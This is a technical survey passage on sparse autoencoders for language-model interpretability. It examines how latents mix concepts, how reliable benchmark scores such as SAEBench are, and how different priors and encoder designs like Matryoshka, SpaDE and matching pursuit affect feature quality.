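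Overlap between atoms also has no effect on a reconstruction if the two latents are never active together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, therefore define the effective interference of two latents as

overlap of their atoms × how often both are active × average product of their values when both are active.

If two atoms of length one have a dot product of 0.6, and their latents are active together on 1% of tokens with an average activation product of 10 on those tokens, their effective interference is 0.6 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.06. If the latents are never active together, it is zero. The atoms' contributions reinforce each other when the value is positive and partly cancel when it is negative.

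In SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, overlap between atoms across the whole dictionary increased during training, while effective interference fell from its peak. The SAEs were mainly separating latents that were often active together. These latents tended to have perpendicular atoms when the encoder had to use the same directions as the atoms, with no offsets or rescaling. In most SAEs, however, the encoder can learn its own directions. Their atoms could then overlap while the encoder limited how much one latent's contribution affected another's value.

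These findings complicate the use of average overlap to choose L0. Atoms may overlap because the SAE has mixed concepts or because the encoder lets related latents share a direction without confusing them. Costa and Tolooshams acknowledge that effective interference doesn't measure interpretability either. In absorption, for example, the atoms for "short" and "starts with S" overlap. But the "starts with S" latent wrongly stays off when the "short" latent is on, so their effective interference is zero on those tokens.

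The experiments add evidence that trained SAEs fall short of the theoretical optimum. If the active latents had the best possible values, the remaining error would be perpendicular to their atoms. Costa and Tolooshams found that the part of the error along those atoms shrank during training but never reached zero. The encoder could therefore have reduced the error further by changing only the values of the active latents.

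### Whether the remedy lies in the data

If co-occurrence causes mixing, changing which concepts occur together should reduce the mixing. Mencattini and colleagues argue that reducing polysemanticity without raising rate or distortion requires "changing the training distribution, not the architecture or the optimizer", but in their conclusion they call for work on all three.

In the three-concept example, changing the data could help. Suppose a researcher resamples the text so that i and j appear as a pair, without k, 10% of the time instead of 30%, and each appears alone 20% of the time instead of 10%. Separate atoms for j and k now lose 0.40. The joint dictionary loses 0.50 with all-or-nothing latents, so the most accurate dictionary changes from mixed to monosemantic although the SAE is the same. With graded latents, the joint dictionary loses only 0.25, so this amount of resampling might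 not be enough. An offset for the missing concept would reduce the separate atoms' loss to 0.24, almost the same as the joint dictionary's.

Resampling also can't separate concepts that are linked by definition. No text contains a labrador without a dog, or the word "short" without an initial "s". A researcher can make the narrower concept rarer, but absorption still means one fewer active latent each time that concept occurs. Resampling is therefore more promising for concepts that only tend to appear together, such as a topic and its usual writing style.

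Dorrell's experiments support the idea that the training data shape the dictionary. He checked whether pairs of latents in an SAE trained on web text at block 8 of GPT-2 small satisfied his conditions for a minimum. Among about 3,700 latents, no pair violated the conditions on the training distribution or on English Wikipedia, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. On French text, for example, a latent for French loanwords was active so often that it was on whenever a certain grammatical latent was, which made the two a parent and child. A pair of latents can therefore be stable on one dataset and unstable on another. This also suggests a drawback of resampling, because a dictionary that is optimal for the altered text may not be optimal for the text the researcher wants to study.

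Other remedies don't change the data. Raising L0 from 5 to 11 was enough to recover every concept in the synthetic experiment, though it made the code less sparse. Changing the loss can also help. Matryoshka SAEs require small groups of latents at the start of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, which discourages absorption but makes those groups hedge like narrow SAEs. Chanin and colleagues gave the smaller groups less weight in the loss so that the two effects partly cancelled. On Gemma-2-2B, this improved several scores, including detection of concepts from a few latents, compared with both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs. However, one score for removing unwanted concepts was better when the smaller groups had more weight.

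These results show that researchers can reduce mixing in practice without changing the training text. They are consistent with the theory, since trained SAEs can improve without reaching its limit and a higher L0 is one of the tradeoffs it allows. The evidence that altering the data reduces mixing is weaker so far, because Mencattini and colleagues didn't train any language-model SAEs on altered data.

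## How interpretability is scored, and how far the scores can be trusted

In synthetic data, researchers know the true concepts and can measure how much each atom mixes them. They don't know the true concepts in a language model, so they rely on indirect scores, most often those in *SAEBench*. One of its eight metrics covers reconstruction, and the other seven test whether the latents separate concepts that a person would want to keep apart.

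### How each score works

The k-latent probes in *SAEBench* resemble those in Deshpande's concept test. The original version uses 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, such as identifying the profession in a biography or the programming language of a file. A newer version, sae-probes, uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks. Both versions use only the latents' values, so a good result doesn't show that the atoms point in sensible directions.

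Automated description scores have the same limitation. *SAEBench* draws 1,000 latents at random, and for each one a language model reads texts that activate it and writes a description. A language model then uses the description to predict which of 14 other texts activate the latent. Four are drawn from texts that activate it, and ten are random. The score is the share of correct predictions. Since a random text seldom activates a given latent, a model that always answered "no" would score about 10/14, or 0.71, so even a useless description can seem to score well. Using random texts also makes it fairly easy for an overly broad description to score well. For example, "legal language" could do well for a latent that responds only to clauses about ending a contract, because ten random texts are unlikely to include any other legal writing.

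To measure splitting and absorption, *SAEBench* fits an ordinary probe for each first letter and starts a main group with the latent that best detects that letter. It adds latents to the group as long as each raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, and a group of two or more indicates splitting. It measures absorption on tokens that the probe classifies correctly but for which the main group supplies less of the letter's direction than the activation contains. If the main latents contribute 1 unit along that direction and other latents contribute 3, the token's absorption rate is 3/(1 + 3) = 0.75.

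Unlike Chanin and colleagues' original measure, this one includes partial absorption and absorption shared among several latents. But at the default settings, any latent with a positive contribution counts as absorbing, even if its atom overlaps with the letter's direction by chance. The test also covers only 26 concepts, all about spelling.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether switching off latents affects one concept without affecting others. It starts with ordinary probes for several classes, such as dentist, architect and accountant, and switches off the N latents most relevant to one class. If switching off the latents for dentist lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by an average of 2, the score is 0.18.

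Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a biased probe, such as one trained only on male professors and female nurses, which may use gender to predict profession. The test switches off the N latents most relevant to gender and measures how much of the accuracy lost to the bias returns. If the biased probe is right 60% of the time on balanced data, rising to 69% with those latents off, and an unbiased probe is right 90% of the time, the score is (69 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 0.3. TPP and SCR each use only two datasets, and both depend on the choice of N.

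RAVEL tests whether latents can change one fact about an entity without changing others. It copies selected latent values from one entity to another. For example, copying values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" might make the network place Paris in Japan, and the score is higher if the network still associates Paris with the French language. A training procedure selects which latents to copy, so an SAE can score well even if no single latent represents the country. The remaining metric, unlearning, measures whether setting some latents to negative values removes knowledge of dangerous biology but leaves other knowledge intact.

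### Scoring against known features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates activations from 16,384 known feature directions in 768 dimensions, with about 34 features active at a time. Many of the features form trees, in which a child can be active only when its parent is, and siblings are never active together. The SAEs have fewer latents (4,096) than there are features, because this is probably also true of SAEs for language models.

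One of the main scores, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), pairs each atom with a different true direction so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible, then averages the similarities. Suppose the true directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The atoms (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have an MCC of (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9, even though the second atom mixes two features. Two copies of (1, 0) don't mix features, but their MCC is only 0.5 because one copy has to pair with (0, 1). As Mencattini and colleagues point out, MCC therefore measures the quality of the whole dictionary rather than polysemanticity. The other main score treats each latent as a detector for the feature its atom matches best and computes the detector's F1 score.

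Better reconstruction did not reliably come with better recovery. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 despite reconstructing poorly. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time to explain what the earlier ones left over, had the best reconstruction but did poorly on both recovery scores. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the features in fewer dimensions, matching-pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance while their MCC and F1 fell, seemingly because their reconstruction benefited from chance overlaps between feature directions. The two architectures ranked the same when the strength of correlations and the depth of the trees changed. However, the data was built so that every feature is a direction, and nobody knows which settings would best imitate a real network.

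Researchers can also use known features to test the *SAEBench* scores. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on this synthetic data, using five architectures and seven sparsity levels. He then built synthetic versions of three scores and measured the rank correlation between each score and MCC across the SAEs, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order.

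| Score | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes for single features (k = 1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (N = 10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (N = 10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Probing tracked recovery best, but it stopped distinguishing between SAEs long before they recovered the features perfectly. With 16 latents, probes on nearly all the SAEs detected single features with over 99% accuracy, while the SAEs' MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. SCR was much less trustworthy. Even at N = 10, an artificial SAE with the exact features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

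On Gemma-2-2B, TPP and SCR at N = 500 also fell as SAEs trained for longer, and Chanin recommends against using either. This weakens part of the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs, which led on five *SAEBench* metrics, including TPP and SCR. Their lead on absorption, RAVEL and probing remains, and the synthetic results support it. The synthetic test can't cover automated descriptions, which need texts, or RAVEL, which needs a real language model.

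### Comparison with ordinary probes

An SAE with a high score may still not be the best tool for finding a concept. As Chanin recounts, Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes on SAE latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression when training examples were scarce, some labels were wrong, or the test data differed from the training data. These are conditions in which a short list of meaningful inputs might have helped. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in 2025 on a safety-related probing task.

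SAEs fall short even when the concepts are directions in the network, so a lack of such directions may not be the only reason they do poorly. On the synthetic data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso fitted ordinary probes for the 4,096 most common features and got an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAEs reached about 0.88. The probes were trained with labels and could learn a cut-off, whereas a latent counted as active at any value above zero, so weak false activations lowered its F1. Raising L0 made the latents miss fewer occurrences of their features but also produced more false activations.

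SAEs do beat a weaker baseline in *SAEBench*. On Gemma-2-2B, probes on k SAE latents were clearly more accurate than probes on k raw activation coordinates, whose accuracy was 65%. Xiao and Wilson found the opposite near the final layer of smaller models, so the advantage may depend on the network and the layer.

### Random dictionaries and random networks

To find out what affects the scores, Chanin made two damaged copies of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. The first kept the original encoder but had shuffled atoms, so each latent was active on the same tokens as before but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The second had random weights throughout and about the same L0 as the original.

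| Score | Trained SAE | Shuffled atoms | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probes, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated descriptions | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

(Some of the scores used fewer tasks or latents than usual, so they are comparable only within the table.)

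Shuffling ruins the dictionary but leaves the probing and description scores unchanged. Evaluating the dictionary's atoms therefore requires a score that uses them, such as RAVEL. The random SAE's description score of 0.694 is close to what a judge would get by always answering "no". Its probing scores are well above the 0.5 expected from guessing on balanced tasks, so 0.75 is a more sensible baseline. The TPP result is less convincing, because the trained SAE's score of 0.046 had a spread of 0.029 across three runs.

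Partly random SAEs score closer to trained SAEs than fully random ones do. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values. With five-latent probes, these SAEs trailed fully trained ones by only 3–8%. A version whose atoms could move only slightly preserved the network's predictions about as well as a fully trained ReLU SAE, and sometimes better. Chanin summarises the paper as showing that random baselines match trained SAEs on automated descriptions, probing and causal editing. His own fully random SAE did much worse, but its only trained part was a cut-off tuned to match L0. The two results are compatible if training part of an SAE is enough to reach most of a fully trained SAE's score. In that case, a high score is poor evidence that the SAE has learned the right dictionary.

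Another control trains SAEs in the usual way, but on a network with random weights. *SAEBench* compares SAEs trained on layer 10 of Pythia-1B with SAEs trained on the same network before it was trained. The SAEs for the trained network did much better on probing and SCR, only slightly better on automated descriptions, and worse on TPP.

The descriptions may still be accurate, because an untrained network passes along information about which words are in the text. Ordinary probes on its activations were right 84% of the time, compared with 94% for the trained network. A latent that responds to a particular word can therefore have an accurate description in either network, so a good description score is little evidence that the latent reveals something the network has learned. The TPP result is harder to interpret, because the score measures changes in probe accuracy and the probes on the untrained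 network were less accurate to begin with.

### An audit based on the theory of mixing

Mencattini and colleagues tried to judge the scores without knowing the true concepts, using their theory that making latents less polysemantic can reduce accuracy or sparsity. They took published results for TopK and ReLU SAEs trained on Gemma and looked for pairs in which SAE A had no more active latents and no more error than SAE B, and was strictly better on at least one. Since A is under tighter limits, they expected it to be at least as polysemantic as B. If a score rated A as less polysemantic, they counted an inversion. A random score would produce inversions in half the pairs.

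| Score | Inversions, TopK | Inversions, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Automated descriptions | 89% | 99% |
| Unlearning | 76% | 79% |
| SCR | 61% | 86% |
| TPP | 53% | 86% |
| Absorption | 48% | 77% |
| Splitting | 44% | 41% |
| k-latent probes | 35% | 71% |

The theorem doesn't support this test, so these numbers are weaker evidence against automated descriptions than they appear. The theorem limits only how low an SAE's polysemanticity can be at a given L0 and error. Suppose the minimum is 0.3 within A's limits and 0.1 within B's looser ones. The trained SAEs could still have values of 0.35 and 0.5, making A less polysemantic than B. Even a perfect measure of polysemanticity would then produce an inversion without contradicting the theorem.

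The test still wouldn't work if it compared only the best SAEs within each set of limits. Every SAE that meets A's limits also meets B's, so the best score within B's limits is always at least as good as the best within A's. That would be true even if the scores were random numbers, so the comparison can't separate good scores from bad ones.

The choice of pairs probably also affects the result. The SAEs trained for *SAEBench* have about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents. Among TopK SAEs of the same width, allowing more active latents normally reduces the error, so neither SAE in a pair is ahead on both sparsity and error. Most of the pairs therefore probably compare a wider SAE, A, with a narrower one, B. *SAEBench* found that description scores rise with width and are often higher for sparser SAEs, which would produce many inversions. The wider SAE may still not be cleaner, because wider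 SAEs hedge less but absorb more.

Mencattini and colleagues describe the audit as evidence of misalignment, not a definitive measurement of interpretability, but even calling it evidence of misalignment seems too strong. The inversion rates don't show that automated descriptions (89%) are misleading or that k-latent probing (35%) is sound. The correlation with known features is much better evidence for probing, and there is no comparable evidence for or against automated descriptions.

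### Whether the scores predict successful steering

Researchers can use an SAE to steer a network by adding a multiple of an atom to the network's activations to push its output towards a concept. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs with better automated descriptions are also better for steering in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*. They trained 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three language models, five architectures and six sparsity levels.

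For each SAE, they steered the network towards 100 described concepts as it responded to ordinary instructions. They used half the instructions to choose the steering strength and the other half to test it. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response rated 0 on any of them scores 0.

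The two scores were weakly related. Kendall's rank correlation was 0.30 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.42), so, ignoring ties, the SAE with better descriptions also steered better in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, with an L0 of about 50, and −0.22 at an L0 of about 520, although the interval for −0.22 includes zero. Each L0 group still mixes three language models and five architectures, so some of the correlation could arise because one language model is easier both to describe and to steer.

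Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the network's next-token probabilities. This improved steering scores by an average of 52.5% over the best earlier selection method, but the correlation between steering scores and description scores fell to about zero.

The shuffled SAE suggests that the relationship is weak because descriptions concern what activates a latent, while steering depends on what its atom does to later layers. Its description score was as good as the original's, but steering with its atoms would push the network in the wrong directions. The study also compares averages over whole SAEs, so it can't show whether latents with better descriptions steer better than others in the same SAE.

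### What a small difference can show

Even a score that measures the right thing can be too noisy for a particular comparison. Chanin scored the same Gemma-2-2B SAE five times with different random seeds. From the spread of those scores, he calculated that two SAEs scored once each must differ by about 3.9 standard deviations for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
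|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents (accuracy) | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated descriptions | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Original probes, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

These thresholds cover only randomness in the scoring, and training adds further randomness. Chanin also trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in a single setting, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measurements separated the versions reliably. Four of these came from the basic reconstruction metrics, and the other three were RAVEL, sae-probes with one latent, and sae-probes with five. With the original one-latent probes, a different version scored best for each training seed.

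The best version also depended on which score was used. The average rank correlation between the informative metrics was 0.08, compared with 0.44 for a set of SAEs that differed more in architecture and sparsity. Most new training objectives make small changes, so researchers usually have to compare similar SAEs, where the scores agree least.

Deshpande's five-latent result on Pythia-160M, a drop of 0.0039 in AUROC, is a difference of this size and comes from a single pair of SAEs. *SAEBench* also found that its concept-based scores showed different patterns on Pythia-160M than on Gemma-2-2B, possibly because the smaller model represents the concepts less well.

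Showing that an objective produces cleaner features would take several training seeds per objective and a comparison at several values of L0, since many of the scores change with sparsity. It would also take at least one score that depends on the atoms, because probes and descriptions would give the same result if the atoms were shuffled. A change of a few thousandths in one score isn't enough, though it can be a good reason to train more SAEs.

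## Priors on the code of a single activation

Deshpande's task prior affects latents only through the reconstruction. Researchers who want to directly influence how an SAE divides an activation into latents have to change the code prior, by rewriting the penalty or redesigning the encoder. Some of these changes produced different features, while others turned out to be equivalent to an existing penalty.

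### Why L1 shrinks latents

The L1 penalty uses one coefficient both to switch latents off and to limit their size. Suppose an activation overlaps with a single unit-length atom by an amount a, and let z be the latent's value. Leaving out a constant, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is below λ/2. With λ = 1, a latent that should be 5.8 becomes 5.3, and one that should be 1 becomes 0.5. Raising λ to switch off more weak latents also shrinks the strong ones.

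Goodfellow, Courville and Bengio (2012), in *Large-Scale Feature Learning With Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding*, point out that the Laplace prior makes values near zero the most likely even for an active latent. They see little reason why a feature's rarity should determine its strength when it occurs. The Laplace prior also gives an exact zero a probability of zero, so zeros appear in a sparse code only because the algorithm picks the single most probable code.

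L1 can also leave latents permanently dead. If training pushes a latent's input below zero on every token, the ReLU passes back no gradient, so the latent can't recover. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) give each latent its own L1 coefficient, which is lower when the latent's recent average value is higher, and add a small L2 penalty (the sum of the squared latents). On synthetic data with heavily overlapping atoms, about 41% of latents died with their method, compared with over 95% for TopK at typical sparsity levels. But they trained TopK without the extra loss term that researchers normally use to revive dead latents, so the practical advantage is probably smaller. Because the averages include tokens on which the latent is off, a latent for a rare concept gets a heavy penalty even if its value is high when it is active.

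### Separating whether a latent is on from how large it is

A spike-and-slab prior treats these as two questions. Latent i is on with probability pᵢ, and if it is on, its size sᵢ comes from a Gaussian with mean μᵢ and variance vᵢ. The spike is the probability of an exact zero, and the slab is the spread of sizes when the latent is on. Taking the negative logarithm, as in the derivation of the L1 loss, shows that turning on a latent costs

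log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ) + (sᵢ − μᵢ)²/2vᵢ.

The first term is a penalty that doesn't depend on the latent's size. For a latent that is on for 1% of tokens, it is ln 99, or about 4.6. The second term pulls the latent towards its own typical size instead of towards zero.

If the slab is very wide, the prior barely penalizes the size of active values, leaving only a penalty for each active latent. JumpReLU SAEs already penalize the number of active latents (L0) and leave values above the threshold unchanged. For an SAE that outputs a single best code, a spike-and-slab prior with a wide slab therefore gives nearly the same objective as JumpReLU. A spike-and-slab prior adds something only if the typical size or frequency of each latent is informative.

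Goodfellow and colleagues went further and estimated a probability distribution over codes. The exact calculation is intractable, so they repeatedly updated the estimates for all latents, lowering a latent's estimate when others accounted for the same part of the input. Their features classified CIFAR-10 images better than ordinary sparse coding did when labels were scarce, but they didn't test whether people could name the features. *Variational Sparse Paired Autoencoders (vsPAIR) for Inverse Problems and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) replaces the repeated updates with an encoder that outputs each latent's probability of being on and the mean and spread of its size. It is designed to recover signals from indirect measurements, so it provides no evidence about features in language models.

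### Variational SAEs with a fixed variance

A variational SAE also replaces each latent with a distribution, usually a Gaussian without a spike. The encoder outputs a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ, and the latent's value is μᵢ plus random noise of size σᵢ. The loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + β × KL divergence from the prior,

where the prior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 for every latent. The hope is that noise will limit how much information each latent can carry. If a latent's mean varies across tokens only as much as the noise does, the latent can carry at most half a bit. Small distinctions between nearly identical latents should then disappear, leaving more general features.

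Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on a one-layer language model, using SAEs with 2,048 latents, 256 of them active per token. They found that public implementations fix the variance at 1 by default and never sample. The KL term then reduces to

½(μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μₘ²),

so the variational SAE is simply a TopK SAE with an L2 penalty. Given the same weights and data, the two programs' loss functions agreed to within rounding error.

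Trained SAEs from the two programs nevertheless differed greatly at first. Baker and Li traced the gap to five implementation details:

- whether the program phased in the KL term over the first 1,000 steps
- how it handled the offsets
- the initial length of the atoms
- whether it applied a projection to the atoms' gradients
- the random distribution from which it drew the initial atoms

When they matched all five, with 13 training runs per version, the difference in explained variance was 0.0003, too small to detect. It had been 0.018 with only the first three matched. Adding the L2 penalty to a plain TopK SAE lowered explained variance by 0.054, from 0.900 to 0.846. Implementation details can therefore change explained variance a third as much as the prior under study does, which is a reason for caution when a paper compares its new SAE with a baseline from someone else's code.

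The L2 penalty made the SAE use its latents more evenly. In the plain TopK SAE, 75% of latents were active less than a tenth as often as they would be if all were used equally. With the penalty, almost none were. But more even use doesn't make latents more general, and L2 doesn't favor representing a concept with a single clean latent. If one latent of size c represents a concept, the sum of squares is c². Splitting c equally between two latents with the same atom lowers the sum to c²/2. The L1 norm is c in both cases.

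### What happens when the noise is switched on

Baker and Li tested sampling with a learned variance at values of β from 0.0001 to 1. The best explained variance was 0.329, compared with 0.900 for the plain TopK SAE. Removing the KL term raised it only to 0.351, so about 96% of the drop in explained variance came from the sampling noise rather than the pull towards the prior.

The encoder adds the noise before TopK chooses which latents to keep, and many latents have almost the same value near the cutoff, so the noise largely determines which ones stay on. In a trained SAE without noise, the median gap between the 256th and 257th largest latents was 0.0001, while the smallest noise the program allows is about 0.05. In one trained SAE, 71% of the selected latents were not among the 256 with the largest means, and 24% had a mean of zero and were on only because of the noise.

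Two passes over the same token shared only about 50 of their 256 active latents, compared with 32 expected for two random selections. Researchers can't use a code this unstable to determine which concepts a token contains, regardless of what the individual latents represent. As Baker and Li lowered the starting noise, explained variance rose from 0.25 to 0.75, and the overlap between passes also increased.

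JumpReLU failed differently. Strong noise moved L0 far from its target of 256, to as low as 122. At noise levels where L0 stayed near the target, two passes still selected mostly the same latents. But explained variance fell to between 0.68 and 0.79, from 0.92 without noise, so unstable selection isn't the only way noise harms reconstruction.

These experiments cover one layer of one small model. One latent in eight was active, compared with one in 500 in Deshpande's SAEs, and the gap at the cutoff might be wider in a sparser code. Baker and Li suggest building the randomness into the selection step or using a spike-and-slab prior, but tested neither.

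In an appendix, they compared one variational SAE with fixed variance to a TopK SAE, both trained on Pythia-70M. Only 1,474 of the variational SAE's 8,192 latents were live. Since switching off a single concept can be easier with fewer latents, they cut the TopK SAE to its 1,474 most used latents. The variational SAE then scored higher on SCR (0.102 against 0.020) but lower on TPP (0.106 against 0.191). Chanin advises against using either score, so the comparison doesn't show which SAE has cleaner latents. It also can't show whether noise helps, because neither SAE used sampling.

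### Priors that link latents to each other

All the priors so far treat latents as independent. A series of posts on the forum LessWrong, by a group that includes Baker and Li, proposes priors in which related latents vary together. A block prior makes latents in the same category correlated and those in different categories independent. A graph prior links individual pairs. Li, Panteleev and colleagues (2025), in *From Oragnized Shelves to Layered Catalogs*, show that without sampling, a Gaussian graph prior reduces to a penalty of

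wᵢⱼ(zᵢ − zⱼ)²

for each linked pair, where wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link. This again turns a variational prior into an ordinary penalty, though one that standard SAEs don't have.

The penalty affects interpretability because it encourages related latents to be active together, even when only one of the concepts is present. For example, if the latents for dogs and cats have a link of strength 1, the penalty is 25 for a token with a dog latent of 5 and a cat latent of 0, but zero for a token with both at 5.

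Li and colleagues tested the graph penalty on GPT-2 with crosscoders, which resemble SAEs but relate activations at different layers. They built the graph from similarities between sentence embeddings. To test whether the latents captured its structure, they measured how well the latents recovered each item's 64 nearest neighbors in the graph.

| Penalty | Explained variance | Average share of tokens on which a latent is active | Precision for 64 neighbors | Ranking score for 64 neighbors |
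|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.940 | 7% | 0.0129 | 0.213 |
| Graph | 0.935 | 15% | 0.0134 | 0.209 |
| Independent Gaussian | 0.687 | 87% | not reported | not reported |

The independent Gaussian prior did badly, as expected from an L2 penalty with no TopK to enforce sparsity. Li and colleagues conclude that the graph penalty preserves local neighborhoods better than L1, but its advantage in precision was only 0.0005, and L1 did slightly better on the ranking score. The graph version also used about twice as many active latents to reach similar accuracy. These results show that a graph penalty can replace L1 without much loss of reconstruction, but not that it gives latents the graph's structure or makes them easier to name.

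### Assumptions built into the encoder

An SAE can favor certain concepts even if its loss contains no explicit prior. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the last step of many encoders as finding the nearest allowed code. ReLU allows any code without negative entries, while TopK also requires that at most K entries be nonzero. The set of allowed codes determines the region of activation space in which each latent can be active.

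A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. It can therefore match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. Suppose three concepts lie at 1, 3 and 5 along the same direction. A ReLU latent that is active at 3 must also be active at 1 or at 5. TopK keeps only the k largest latents, so each latent is active in a wedge-shaped region, and these wedges separate concepts mainly by angle. This doesn't help here, because all three concepts lie at the same angle. TopK also uses the same number of latents for every activation, which suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions.

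Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative, SpaDE, whose latents respond to distance from a learned point instead of overlap with a direction. The latents are never negative and always sum to 1, but the number of active latents can vary. With points at 1, 3 and 5, each concept in the example can have its own latent. SpaDE changes both what an atom is and how the encoder chooses it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) explains that atoms that act as points restrict reconstructions to the space between them, whereas atoms that act as directions can produce reconstructions of any length within a cone.

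The first test of the encoders used two-dimensional clusters, each standing for a concept. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had a perfect F1 score of 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but never exceeded 0.5 for one that no straight line could separate. TopK did only moderately well on both clusters, and SpaDE scored 1 on both.

A second test used five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when K exceeded the cluster's dimension, whereas the other encoders used more latents for clusters with more dimensions. BatchTopK might avoid part of this problem because it lets the number of active latents vary between tokens, but Hindupur and colleagues didn't test it.

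SpaDE also had the best detectors on real activations. On a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, its best latents identified parts of speech perfectly. On the image model DINOv2, it had the highest F1 scores for all ten object classes, a few of them perfect. This is good evidence that the encoder can change which concepts get a dedicated latent. However, the tests used mutually exclusive concepts that tend to form clusters, which favors an encoder based on distance, while most tokens in ordinary text carry many concepts at once.

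A concept can be recoverable even if it has no latent of its own. In the example with concepts at 1, 3 and 5, two ReLU latents could switch on at 2 and 4. Their values at the three concepts would be (0, 0), (1, 0) and (3, 1), so the first value minus four times the second is positive only for the middle concept. A probe on both latents could therefore detect that concept perfectly, so the mismatch reduces concept concentration without removing the information.

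### Ordering latents from general to specific

Matryoshka SAEs change the loss so that the order of the latents matters. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) add up the squared errors of several reconstructions. The first uses only an initial group of latents, and each later one adds more latents to the previous group. For Gemma-2-2B, the groups contained 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and all 65,536 latents.

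To see why this discourages absorption, suppose a specific concept appears on 5% of tokens, always together with a general one, and their directions are perpendicular and have length one. A clean dictionary has a first atom for the general concept and a second for the specific one. In an absorbing dictionary, the second atom combines both concepts, and the first latent is off when the specific concept is present. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, so ordinary squared error can't distinguish them. But if the first latent also has to reconstruct the activation alone, the clean dictionary misses only the specific concept, for an average squared error of 0.05. The absorbing one misses both concepts on those tokens, for an average of 0.10. The extra loss therefore favors the clean dictionary, whereas Deshpande's readout term doesn't favor either of two equivalent codes.

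With 40 active latents per token, Bussmann and colleagues found a large effect:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |

The Matryoshka SAEs also did better than BatchTopK on k-latent probes at every sparsity level, although automated descriptions of their latents scored about the same. When Bussmann and colleagues inserted the reconstructions into Gemma, the two kinds of SAE degraded its predictions by similar amounts at higher L0. The Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train.

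Their large gains on SCR and TPP are weak evidence because neither score is reliable. The absorption and probing results agree with the synthetic tests described earlier, and they are the strongest evidence so far that a new prior on the code made features cleaner, even though reconstruction got slightly worse.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that, even with the ordering, the same useful latents may not appear in another training run or at another sparsity level.

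### Choosing latents one at a time

Matching-pursuit SAEs also build in an order, but through how the encoder processes each activation. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduces them based on the idea that concepts at different levels of a hierarchy have perpendicular directions, while concepts at the same level may overlap. The encoder picks the atom that overlaps most with the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on what is left.

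In the earlier worked example, the activation is (3, 5) and the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Their overlaps with the activation are 3, 5 and 5.8, so matching pursuit picks the third atom first, leaving a remainder of (−0.48, 0.36). The second atom matches this best, with an overlap of 0.36. The resulting code is (0, 0.36, 5.8), with a squared error of 0.23. A TopK encoder that used the original overlaps would keep 5 and 5.8, count the same content twice and have a squared error of about 21.8. A trained TopK encoder would do better. But matching pursuit can't reduce the first coefficient it chose, so here it misses the code (0, 1, 5), which has no error.

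On four image models, including CLIP and DINOv2, matching-pursuit SAEs explained more variance than other SAEs with the same number of active latents. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) found a similar advantage on images of handwritten digits. The matching-pursuit SAE's atoms overlapped more than those of other SAEs, but the ones active together overlapped less. The atoms selected first tended to resemble whole digits, and later ones added pen strokes.

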